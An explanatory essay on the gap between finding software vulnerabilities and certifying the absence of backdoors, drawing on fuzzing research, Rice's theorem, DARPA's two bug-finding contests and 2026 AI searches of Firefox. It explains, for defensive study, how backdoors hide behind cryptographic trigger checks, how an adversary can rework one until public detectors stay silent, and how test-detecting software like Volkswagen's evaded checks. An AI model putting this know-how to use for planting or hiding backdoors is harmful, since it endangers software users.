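# Finding Vulnerabilities Versus Certifying the Absence of Backdoors

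## Bugs, backdoors and claims of absence

Security researchers search computer programs for flaws and report the ones they find. Much more rarely, they try to establish that a program or chip contains no hidden function planted deliberately by its maker or by an intruder at the maker's premises. Outsiders easily confuse the two tasks. Automated tools have searched for flaws for decades, and since 2025 AI models have found a great many in widely used software. Governments that buy foreign network equipment and companies that build on free software would like a certificate that nothing has been planted. A clean report usually does not provide one, even from a tool that finds many flaws, partly for reasons of logic and partly because whoever plants a function also chooses how hard it is to find.

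A vulnerability is a flaw, intended or not, that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner did not permit. Whether a behavior reveals a vulnerability depends on the owner's rules. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses. The server should answer a stranger's query if its owner runs it as a public service, but the same answer breaks the rules if the owner meant it for one local network. A claim that a product has no vulnerabilities therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the product may and may not do.

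A backdoor is a function that someone put in deliberately and hid from the user, and that gives someone access or control.

### The parts of a backdoor

Researchers and journalists long used the word "backdoor" loosely, and Thomas and Francillon set out to define it more strictly in *Backdoors* (2018). They argue that every backdoor has four parts and needs all of them to work. The input source is the channel through which the attacker reaches the backdoor. The trigger is the input or condition that activates it, the payload is what it does next, and the privileged state is where the attacker ends up, such as logged in as an administrator.

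One of their examples is a D-Link router whose settings page asked for a password unless the visitor's browser identified itself by a particular string, which contains the word "backdoor" spelled backwards. The input source was the network connection, the trigger was the comparison with that string, and the payload was a jump past the password check. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) includes a backdoor with a more powerful payload, which attackers slipped into the file-transfer server vsFTPd in 2011. A user name containing ":)" opened a command line with full administrator rights. Thomas and Francillon also mention an input that nobody types, the system clock, which could open a backdoor only during a certain period.

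One way to distinguish backdoors from accidental vulnerabilities is to compare four descriptions of the same system: what the developer meant to build, what the product really does, what the user expects, and what an analyst reconstructs by taking the product apart. Formally, each description is a finite state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. A backdoor appears in the developer's description and in the real product but not in the user's description, whereas an accidental vulnerability appears only in the real product until an analyst finds it. Intent therefore shows up in the developer's description, which outsiders cannot access directly.

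Often the code is enough to show intent. If it contains an explicit step from trigger to payload, as with the D-Link string, someone must have written that step, so Thomas and Francillon call the result an intentional backdoor. A more careful author leaves the step out and plants a mistake instead, typically a buffer overflow: the program copies an input into a block of memory without checking that it fits, so an input of the right length and content can overwrite adjacent memory and take over the program. The author knows which input does this, but to everyone else the flaw looks like a common programming mistake. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor, and they concede that nobody can tell it from an accidental vulnerability on technical evidence alone. A project's version history may help by showing who added the line and when, but people still have to judge the motive.

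All eleven real backdoors that they tabulate were explicit. This is weaker evidence about attackers' habits than it looks, since anyone who found a deniable backdoor would normally record it as a bug and fix it, and it would never reach a list of backdoors. Their one deniable case is a demonstration that two researchers, Dennis Andriesse and Herbert Bos, built into the web server Nginx. The modified code uses two variables without first giving them a value. These variables occupy memory where an earlier function left data from the visitor's request, so a malformed request can fill them with an address, and the program jumps there. The payload at that address is hidden inside other, harmless-looking instructions, which is possible because the same bytes yield different instructions when a processor starts reading them at a different offset. An investigator who found only the uninitialized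 variables would see a bug, but would have trouble believing it was an accident after also finding the hidden instructions.

As Kokkonis and colleagues note, ordinary bug-hunting tools look for memory errors, including those planted as backdoors ("bugdoors"). Large bug-finding campaigns therefore probably remove some backdoors without anyone learning that they were backdoors. But this overlap also makes it harder to certify that a program has no backdoor. The certifier has to rule out every exploitable bug, as well as suspicious password checks, because any such bug could be deliberate.

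### One witness or every input

To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher needs one witness: a concrete input that demonstrates the flaw and that anyone can re-run. Write B(x, s) for "the program does something forbidden when it receives input x in state s". The researcher's claim is then

∃x ∃s B(x, s),

there is some input and some state for which this happens. The claim that there is no backdoor has to cover all of them:

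∀x ∀s ¬B(x, s).

No number of harmless runs proves the second formula while any input remains untried. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, applies this to every method that observes only some of a program's executions. Such methods support existential statements, but not the universal claim that a program is secure. His example is Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intrusions. Years of automated testing missed a one-line division by zero that could have disabled it, and a careful manual audit found the bug.

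At a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct. This is practical for small functions. A routine that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take a few seconds to check at a billion tests a second. But a routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 quintillion, which would take 585 years at the same speed.

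Dijkstra's own example was the multiplication circuit of a machine at his university, which took two 27-bit numbers. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he calculates that running all 2^54 cases at 2^14 a second would take roughly 30,000 years. A machine that ran a billion cases a second would finish in seven months, but every added bit of input doubles the work, so the example still largely holds for larger inputs.

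These functions also have no memory. Most programs keep data between inputs, and that data affects what they do. Spring counts the possible contents of 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which a mid-range phone of 2020 could give to a single program. The count has more than eight billion digits.

### Hitting a trigger by chance

With almost no effort, an adversary can make a backdoor that random testing is very unlikely to find. Suppose the backdoor opens on one 64-bit value, the length of eight typed characters, and a tester feeds the program a billion random values a second for a year. That makes about 3.16 × 10^16 tries against 1.84 × 10^19 possible values, so the chance of hitting the right one is about 0.17%. The tester would need about 400 years for an even chance. The adversary can square the number of possible values by doubling the length of the trigger.

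Real tools do far better than blind guessing against a carelessly written trigger. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other signs of error. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and vary those further. If a program compares its input directly with a fixed value visible in its code, the widely used fuzzer AFL++ can split the comparison into single bytes. An input with the right first byte then reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and moves on to the second byte. For an eight-byte value, 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses are enough, whereas blind guessing has to search 2^64 values.

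This works only because the comparison reveals when an input is partly right. The author of a backdoor can prevent that by having the program check the input cryptographically, so that a nearly right value fails in the same way as a completely wrong one. The tester is then back at 0.17% or much less. The backdoor that attackers planted in the xz Utils compression software used a check of this kind.

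### Noticing that something went wrong

Even a fuzzer that hits the trigger may record nothing unusual. A fuzzer needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a run went wrong, and the usual rule is to check whether the program crashed. A well-written backdoor lets someone in without crashing the program, so the run looks like any other successful run.

ROSA, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues built, uses a different oracle. They explain it with sudo, a Unix command that lets a user run programs under another user's name, to which they added a secret password, "let_me_in". All wrong passwords should have much the same effect, an error message. ROSA first fuzzes the program for a minute to collect typical inputs. It then fuzzes for hours and pairs each new input with the collected one that took the most similar path through the code. For each pair, it compares the system calls, which are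 the program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. If these differ, ROSA reports the new input for a person to examine. It would report "let_me_in" because that password makes sudo start a program, which wrong passwords should not do.

The team tried this on 17 backdoors, seven of them real, in repeated runs of eight hours. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs. In the other 24, the fuzzer never produced the trigger, so the new oracle never missed a trigger that the fuzzer produced. On a Belkin router, ROSA failed in all ten runs with standard starting inputs. It succeeded in seven of ten once the researchers supplied inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses, which they could do because they had a good idea of where to aim. The team left out the xz backdoor because no fuzzer could pass its cryptographic check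 in reasonable time. ROSA's detection rate, the share of the backdoors present that a search finds, therefore applies only to backdoors that a fuzzer has some chance of triggering.

LILY, a later tool from the same group, compares each new version of a program with the previous one. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) gave it ten minutes per comparison. It caught planted backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. On clean changes and releases, it raised false alarms in 0.2% and 4.3% of runs, respectively. Taking the 90% at face value, a clean run cuts the odds that a change hides a backdoor to about a tenth of their previous level. For a project that accepts changes from strangers every day, this is well worth ten minutes of computing. But a clean run does not certify that a change has no backdoor, and LILY's developers write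 that there are "no hard guarantees". One reason is that the fuzzer cannot reach all the code. Across 337 code changes in 12 projects, it could reach about 32% of the affected lines on average. Newer test set-ups usually came close to full coverage, but an attacker can look up which set-up a project uses and put the backdoor where it does not reach.

### What a run of clean tests bounds

A series of clean tests puts a statistical upper bound on a program's failure rate. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independently drawn inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

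The bound is sound, but it holds only for inputs drawn the way the testers drew theirs. If they drew them as in ordinary use, the bound limits how often ordinary users will meet a failure. It does not cover the person who planted a 64-bit trigger, who knows the right value and will send it on the first attempt. The 3.16 × 10^16 clean runs from the year of testing described above push the bound down to about one failure in 10^16 inputs. The trigger's true rate is one in 1.84 × 10^19, more than a thousand times lower, so the bound can be correct while the backdoor is there.

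More refined estimates have the same restriction. *STADS* (2018) treats new paths through a program the way an ecologist treats new species, and estimates the probability that the next test input will reveal another. After a hundred hours of one fuzzing campaign, the estimate was about 2 in 100 million. This is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability, provided the same fuzzer generates it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states explicitly that statistical guarantees cover only the detectable flaws within the fuzzer's search space. Its example is an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot generate a low-battery event will never trigger the flaw, however long it runs.

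Sometimes a product can detect that it is being tested, and the results then don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. On a laboratory test stand, the road wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. The software ran the emissions controls in full when the readings matched the official test, and cut them back on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was a deliberate, hidden function with a trigger, but it was not a backdoor because it gave nobody access to anything. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars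 fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Dijkstra ties the limit of testing to treating a mechanism as a black box. He recommends showing that a program is correct by reasoning from its internal structure. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, rules out a tool that could do this for every program. It shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't.

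The reason goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can answer it in every case. If a halting checker existed, one could build a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The same limit applies to backdoors. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and lets an attacker in once P has stopped. The new program has a working backdoor if and only if P stops, so a perfect backdoor checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. Böhme lists a related result by Fred Cohen, that no algorithm can detect malware in general.

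Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could go through every configuration of a real machine. But Spring points out that the number of configurations has eight billion digits, and that a program connected to a network can keep reading and writing without any fixed limit.

Rice's theorem concerns a single method for all programs and leaves open what anyone can prove about a particular one. A reader can see, for example, that a program that prints one word and stops has no backdoor. The theorem also permits a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless, including some harmless ones. Spring describes the existing tools as a collection of specialised instruments, each good at establishing certain properties of certain kinds of system. He also argues that any modern software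 in use always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. This is a sensible working assumption for someone dividing a budget between finding flaws and repairing them quickly, the decision he has in mind. But it does not follow from Rice's theorem, which is compatible with flawless programs and with proofs that they are flawless. Such proofs are easiest when developers write the program and its proof together. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel, a machine-checked proof shows that, for every input, the kernel meets a written specification of what it may do.

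## DARPA's two bug-finding competitions

Hardly any software in daily use comes with a proof like seL4's, so users depend on people and tools that search for flaws. The best records of how well automatic tools search come from two competitions held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Both tested cyber reasoning systems, which find, demonstrate and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), these systems worked on small programs written by DARPA's contractors. In the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), they worked on real open-source software and could use language models. The organisers of the second contest knew how many vulnerabilities they had planted, so one can calculate a detection rate and estimate how many real flaws all the teams missed.

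### How Mayhem searched

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. DARPA sent programs to their systems as binaries, without source code, and cut the machines off from outside help. Each system had to keep its own copies of the programs working, repair their vulnerabilities and attack the rivals' copies. The $2 million first prize went to Mayhem, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Brumley, the head of the company that built Mayhem, describes it in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018).

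Mayhem first translated the machine code into a simpler language that is easier to analyse. It then searched for bugs, mainly by fuzzing and symbolic execution.

Symbolic execution runs a program on a placeholder instead of a concrete input. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number x and crashes if 3x + 7 equals 1,000,000. A fuzzer that guesses blindly has one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash on each try. A symbolic executor keeps x as an unknown and tracks what the program computes from it. At the comparison, it splits the run into two paths, one with the condition 3x + 7 = 1,000,000 and the other with 3x + 7 ≠ 1,000,000. It passes the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and gets x = 333,331. The original program crashes on this value, so the value is a witness.

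In a longer program, the executor collects one condition at each branch. The conditions c₁ to cₖ along a path together form the path condition

φ = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ,

and every input that satisfies φ takes that path. To look for an error on the path, the executor adds a condition that describes the error. For instance, the program might read entry i of a list whose n entries are numbered from 0, which goes wrong if i ≥ n. Any solution of φ ∧ (i ≥ n) is an input that triggers the error. If the solver shows that there is no solution, then no input that takes this path can trigger the error there, and this holds for billions of inputs at once.

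If the executor could finish every path, it would prove the program free of the errors it checked for, but for most programs it can't. Forty independent two-way branches produce 2^40 paths, about 1.1 trillion, and a loop can add another path for every possible number of repetitions. There are also conditions the solver can't solve. If a program accepts an input only when its cryptographic hash equals a stored value, the executor can express that condition, but cryptographers design hashes so that nobody can work backwards from the value to an input. Symbolic execution would therefore find a 64-bit trigger that the program compares directly, but not one that it checks cryptographically.

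Mayhem ran fuzzing and symbolic execution in a loop. The fuzzer tries inputs quickly but gets stuck at narrow comparisons. The symbolic executor is slower, but it can solve such a comparison and give the fuzzer an input that gets past it, which the fuzzer then varies to explore the code behind it. Fuzzing exposed 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33%, but Brumley points out that these figures count only the last step. Often the fuzzer found the bug after the symbolic executor had brought it to the right part of the program. Mayhem also searched near known crashes, since one bug suggests others nearby.

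To prove a vulnerability, an entrant had to submit an attack that the referee could run, and crashing the program was not enough. The attack had to either show control of the processor or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. To show control, it had to make the program jump to an address and load a value into a register, with the referee choosing both the address and the value.

Mayhem defended a program by rewriting its binary. It added general protections that make many attacks harder, whether or not the program has a known flaw, and specific checks wherever it had found a bug. It replayed automatically generated tests to see whether the repaired program still worked and how much slower it had become. If a repair slowed the program by more than 5%, Mayhem might leave the flawed original running, because the slowdown could lose it more points than an attack. DARPA also gave every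 repaired program to the rivals, who could look for a way round the repair or copy it.

### Winning while idle

fuzyll (2016), a security analyst who writes under that name, worked out the scoring from DARPA's documents and data, and one of the finalist teams later confirmed it. For each program in each of 96 rounds, an entrant scored

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still did its job without using too many resources. Security was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the entrant's copy, and fell towards 1 if rivals did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the entrant's own proof worked against a larger share of rivals. An entrant that did everything right earned 400 points for a program. One that did nothing earned 200, or 100 if a rival could break the original program.

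Few entrants beat that second strategy. From the published data, fuzyll calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. It would have come third, behind Mayhem (270,042) and Xandra (262,036), and won $750,000. A perfect entrant would have scored 568,800. The idle system's score may be somewhat too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs could have worked against unrepaired ones.

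Mayhem itself did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data reached it too slowly. It built its entire lead over the imaginary idle system in the first third of the final. In the round-by-round table, that lead was about 11,700 points after round 29 and about 11,500 at the end.

Full marks for security meant only that no rival had shown a working attack. In the qualifying round, DARPA had checked whether entrants repaired the flaws its authors had written into the programs, but it did not do so in the final. Judging by the idle system's total, somebody had a working attack in 259 of 1,422 cases, where a case is one program in one round. In the other 82% of cases, an unrepaired program would have received full marks for security. Even so, fuzyll thinks the design was sound, because DARPA wanted systems that could analyze a flaw well enough to prove it as well as repair it.

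After the final, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference. It finished last with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Brumley thinks machines are better at precision and scale, but look only for the kinds of vulnerability they have been programmed to find. People can invent new kinds of attack, such as inferring a secret from how long a program takes to answer.

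### A small operating system

All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had stripped down for the contest. It offered seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. These let a program receive and send data, wait, obtain and release memory, get random numbers, and stop. A program could not open a file, start another program or read the clock.

This made attacks repeatable and the contest fair. It also made the search easier, because a symbolic executor has to model every system call that can affect what the program does next. *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of the system that won the second competition, describes the earlier contest as a "controlled testbed of simplified *binaries*". Some backdoors could not have existed on DECREE, such as one that opens at a certain time of day or the secret sudo password that starts another program.

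The final showed that a machine can take an unfamiliar binary and produce a working attack and a tested repair without human help. It did not show how often a machine would succeed on a web browser or an operating system. Mayhem's builders had some evidence from real software, since they had run it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each. For 250 of them, fewer than 2%, it produced an attack that opened a command line. This was an impressive yield for the money, but nobody knew how many bugs the programs contained, so the results gave no detection rate.

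### Adding language models

DARPA drew the projects for its AI Cyber Challenge from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. They included the data-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers planted vulnerabilities that resembled past ones, and also counted a few real bugs they found while preparing. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change to its code. Seven of the 42 teams in the 2024 semifinal went on to the final, which opened in June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

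In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the code of all seven systems and analysed the competition's database. The group includes organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta, so they had unusually good access but were partly assessing their own work.

The finalists still used fuzzers but added language models to help them. In six of the seven systems, a model created inputs for the fuzzer to start from. It read the source code to determine what format the program expected, then wrote a short Python script that produced suitable files. Some systems called the model again when the fuzzer stopped reaching new code. The models did part of the job that symbolic execution had done for Mayhem, and only Team Atlanta's system still used a form of symbolic execution.

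Five systems also used models to search for vulnerabilities more directly. They first listed suspicious places in the code, usually using static analysis, which examines code without running it. An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, then tried to build an input that triggered the suspected flaw. It could use a debugger and see which lines its last attempt had reached. Three teams split this step between two agents, one to find an input that reached the suspicious code and another to modify that input to cause a crash. The systems often passed failed inputs to the fuzzer, since a nearly correct input is a good starting point.

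To measure what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on each planted vulnerability, three times for up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63. It did better in C projects (30 of 40) than in Java projects (4 of 23), where inputs tend to need more structure. The finalists found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzer missed. In 15 of those 22, the task was limited to a recent change, which roughly narrowed where the systems had to look. Some flaws lay behind compression, or behind a step that converts text into a standard form. A model could read the code for that step and write an input that would have the required form after passing through it.

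The fourth-placed system had a simple design. It ran 23 separate strategies, each in its own script, and AI had written over 90% of the code. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock et al., 2025) reports that the system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as a flaw that could cause a crash through a harness, a small program that feeds data into the project. Many crashes came from sanitizers, checks that developers build into a test version to stop the program when it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. An input that reproduced the crash earned up to two points, and a working patch earned up to six. Entrants could also earn up to one point for each assessment of a bug report that the organisers supplied, and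 more for correctly matching inputs, patches and reports. Most of these values fell by up to half as time ran out.

### Two counts of the same result

Teams in the final found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. At the award ceremony in August 2025, the program manager, Carney, gave the total as 70, which put the rates at 77% and 61% (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). An editor's note in DARPA's official announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), now corrects the total to 63, and Zhang and colleagues list all 63 individually. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but the 43 patched are 80% of the 54 identified. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%.

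The 86% figure combines the results of seven systems. Sheng and colleagues report that their system found 28 vulnerabilities. If six of those were real rather than planted, it found 22 of the planted ones, or about 35%. Someone who runs only that system cannot rely on the combined rate.

DARPA also reported that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. Much of this was the same code counted more than once, since the 24 projects in the scored tasks had fewer than 10 million lines in total. Seven tasks, for example, used Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines.

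The counts of real, unplanted vulnerabilities differ too. DARPA reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. One project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Part of the gap may come from how each side grouped similar crashes. For example, the longer list includes three integer overflows in one program and several cases of PDFBox running out of stack space.

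The widely quoted cost of $152 was the average for each successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle of matched findings. Carney put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, but DARPA counted only 72 distinct vulnerabilities, planted and real. One team submitted more than 1,200 proofs against the same flaw, which may explain part of the gap. The spending comes to about $5,000 per distinct vulnerability, which may still be cheap compared with a skilled person's time but is more than 30 times the quoted figure.

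### Reliability and the remaining misses

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to the stability of their systems. Wireshark's compiled test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the sharp drop in activity of the second- and third-placed systems midway through the final. Lacrosse, in last place, ran out of memory on the machine that coordinated all the others and did not recover. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and simple patching would have placed in the top three.

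DARPA also scored accuracy, multiplying a team's score for each task by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the team's submissions on that task that were correct. An r of 0.5 lowers the score by only about 6%, but the penalty grows quickly below that. Theori submitted many bad patches on a few tasks and lost 16.3 points, which dropped it from second place to third. It was willing to patch flaws without first proving them, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches of this kind. Team Atlanta's own system could do the same, but after long debate the team decided to patch only flaws it had proved.

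All seven finalists missed nine planted vulnerabilities. According to figures in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary fuzzer had found two of these, so engineering problems may explain those misses. Neither the finalists nor the fuzzer found the other seven. Two of the hardest were in curl, behind several steps of encoding or encryption. A model had to calculate exactly through every step, and small errors added up. In PDFBox, several flaws made the program hang or run out of memory. The fuzzer kept triggering the same easy hang and never reached the deeper flaws, and no team's system temporarily patched the easy one to continue.

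The misses in curl only partly resemble a well-protected trigger. A better model, or one with a calculator, can undo an encoding or a cipher whose key is in the program. The finalists used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are much weaker than those that searched Firefox in 2026. A check for a digital signature would be a different kind of obstacle, because the program contains only what it needs to verify a signature, and nobody can produce a signature from that.

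Detecting some other flaws depended heavily on the test set-up. One flaw in systemd, a set of core programs on most Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs. In the notation used earlier, they had the right input x but had not put the program into the state s in which it fails. Another flaw, in a video decoder, was detected only with one particular sanitizer, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

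### Patches that pass every test

A patch is also a small claim of absence, since it is supposed to remove a flaw for every input. DARPA tested each patch against every proof of the flaw produced by any team or the organisers, and also tested the program's normal functions. This is much stricter than checking a single crash, but it still covers only a finite set of inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often patches that pass such tests are still wrong. They gave two general patching agents the planted vulnerabilities and working proofs of them, and two experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts judged that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, a coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. Some patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause, for example by limiting how often a loop could run. One patch produced wrong colours at the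 edges of images. The experts rejected 16% and 21% of patches from the two highest-scoring teams, whose systems did more checking of their own.

The agents that wrote these patches were trying to remove the flaw. The tests caught many of their mistakes, but at least a third of the patches that passed were still wrong. Someone who wanted to leave a backdoor could design a patch to pass the same tests.

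### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The planted vulnerabilities also allow an estimate of how many real ones went unfound. The method, known as fault seeding, goes back to the software engineer Harlan Mills in the early 1970s. Testers plant S faults, search the program, and find s of the planted faults and n real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the search should turn up about the same share of both. With N for the total number of real faults,

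n / N ≈ s / S, and therefore N ≈ n × S / s.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They release marked fish into a lake and see what share of a later catch carries a mark.

According to the numbers from the award ceremony, the teams found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities, or 77%. If they found real ones at the same rate, their 18 real finds imply a total of about 23 (18 × 70/54), of which they missed five. With the corrected count of 63 planted vulnerabilities, the estimated total is 21 (18 × 63/54), of which they missed three.

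| Planted | Real ones found | Detection rate | Implied total | Implied missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (first announcement) | 18 | 77% | 23 | 5 |
| 63 (corrected) | 18 | 86% | 21 | 3 |
| 63 (corrected) | 25 (Zhang and colleagues) | 86% | 29 | 4 |

The three estimates are close, but they all assume that real and planted flaws are equally findable, which there are good reasons to doubt here. OSS-Fuzz had already been running on many of these projects, so the easier real bugs were probably gone. Thirty of the 63 planted vulnerabilities were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent code change of at most 1,407 lines, while real bugs elsewhere in the project came with no such hint. The organisers also made sure that each planted flaw could cause a crash through a harness. If the detection rate for real flaws was 30%, for example, 18 finds would imply 60 flaws and 42 misses. Three missed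 flaws is therefore better treated as a low estimate, and it does not cover flaws that no harness reaches.

### When someone picks the hiding place

One can at least argue about whether the planted bugs are representative of accidental ones, but they can't be assumed to represent deliberately hidden functions, because whoever writes one can choose how hard it is to find.

Suppose an analyst runs all seven systems on a program and they report nothing. For a flaw like the planted ones, the chance that all of them miss it is 9/63, or one in seven. By Bayes' rule,

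odds after the search = odds before × P(clean result | flaw) / P(clean result | no flaw).

If the systems never raise a false alarm, the last factor is (1/7)/1, so a clean result cuts the odds of such a flaw to a seventh of what they were. For a backdoor, the probability in the numerator depends on its author. All seven systems are now open source, and running the final round cost about $6,800 per task for all seven combined. An adversary can run them before releasing the program and rework the backdoor until none of them reports it. The probability of a clean result given a backdoor is then close to 1, so the factor is too, and the analyst's clean result barely changes the odds.

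The final included a few planted vulnerabilities in the style of backdoors. Zhang and colleagues mention three that contained the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and that a patch could delete. A fourth, in a Java library for office documents, was disguised and crashed the virtual machine that runs Java programs. No team patched it. But the organisers had designed all of these to cause a crash. The D-Link router's secret string did not cause a crash, so it would not have counted as a vulnerability under the contest's definition.

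DARPA also barred teams from finding the organisers' changes by comparing the contest's code with the public version of a project, or by looking for signs of who had written a line. The ban made sense because a system could otherwise have scored without understanding any code. But these methods are useful against real backdoors, and an investigator would normally be free to use them, so the detection rate only reflects what the systems found without them.

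### No points for a clean verdict

Entrants in both competitions earned points for witnesses and repairs, but they could not declare a program free of vulnerabilities and be scored on whether this was true. The AI Cyber Challenge accepted proofs of vulnerability, patches, assessments of supplied reports, and bundles that linked these, along with unscored reports of an entrant's own findings. A system that found nothing in a project submitted nothing, so it neither gained nor lost points, even if the project had many flaws.

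Assessing supplied bug reports was the task that came closest to certifying a program free of flaws. The organisers sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, five of them false. To call a report incorrect, a system had to conclude that a specific flaw was absent from a specific place, which is far less than clearing a whole program. Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' systems confirmed a report if it matched one of their proofs and otherwise gave no answer. They could not reject a false report, because failing to find a proof was not enough evidence that the flaw was absent. Team Atlanta's system also wrongly confirmed two of the false reports. Two other systems asked a language model to judge whether reports were correct or incorrect, and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. Calling every report correct would have scored 8. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the methods, but these results offer little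 support for trusting the systems with a broader verdict.

Scoring such a verdict would have been difficult in any case, because the organisers' records listed only the flaws they knew about. They planted nothing in at least eight of the tasks, but even these could contain unlisted flaws. The finalists found a real vulnerability in one of them, HertzBeat, a program for monitoring computer systems. If an entrant had declared HertzBeat clean at the start, the organisers, going by their list, would have marked the answer as correct.

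## Repeated AI searches of Firefox in 2026

In 2026, several groups in turn searched Firefox, Mozilla's open-source web browser, with increasingly capable AI models. Firefox is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Nobody has a complete list of its flaws, as DARPA's organisers had of the flaws they planted, but the later finds give some idea of how much the earlier searches missed.

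### From 22 vulnerabilities to 271

By late 2025, Anthropic's models could solve nearly every task in a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so its researchers chose Firefox as a harder test. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they first had Claude Opus 4.6 look in old versions of the browser for flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. The model found a high percentage of them, but it might have read about some during training, so the researchers then had it search the current version for flaws that nobody had reported.

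After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. In this kind of error, a program keeps using memory after giving it up. An attacker who controls what the program stores there next can sometimes take over the program. By the time the researchers had checked and filed this report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Over two weeks, it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148, which it released on February 24 with an advisory, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 148* (2026).

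Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system and ran it with several models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, found 271 vulnerabilities that the engineers fixed in Firefox 150 on April 21. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks these down into 180 rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

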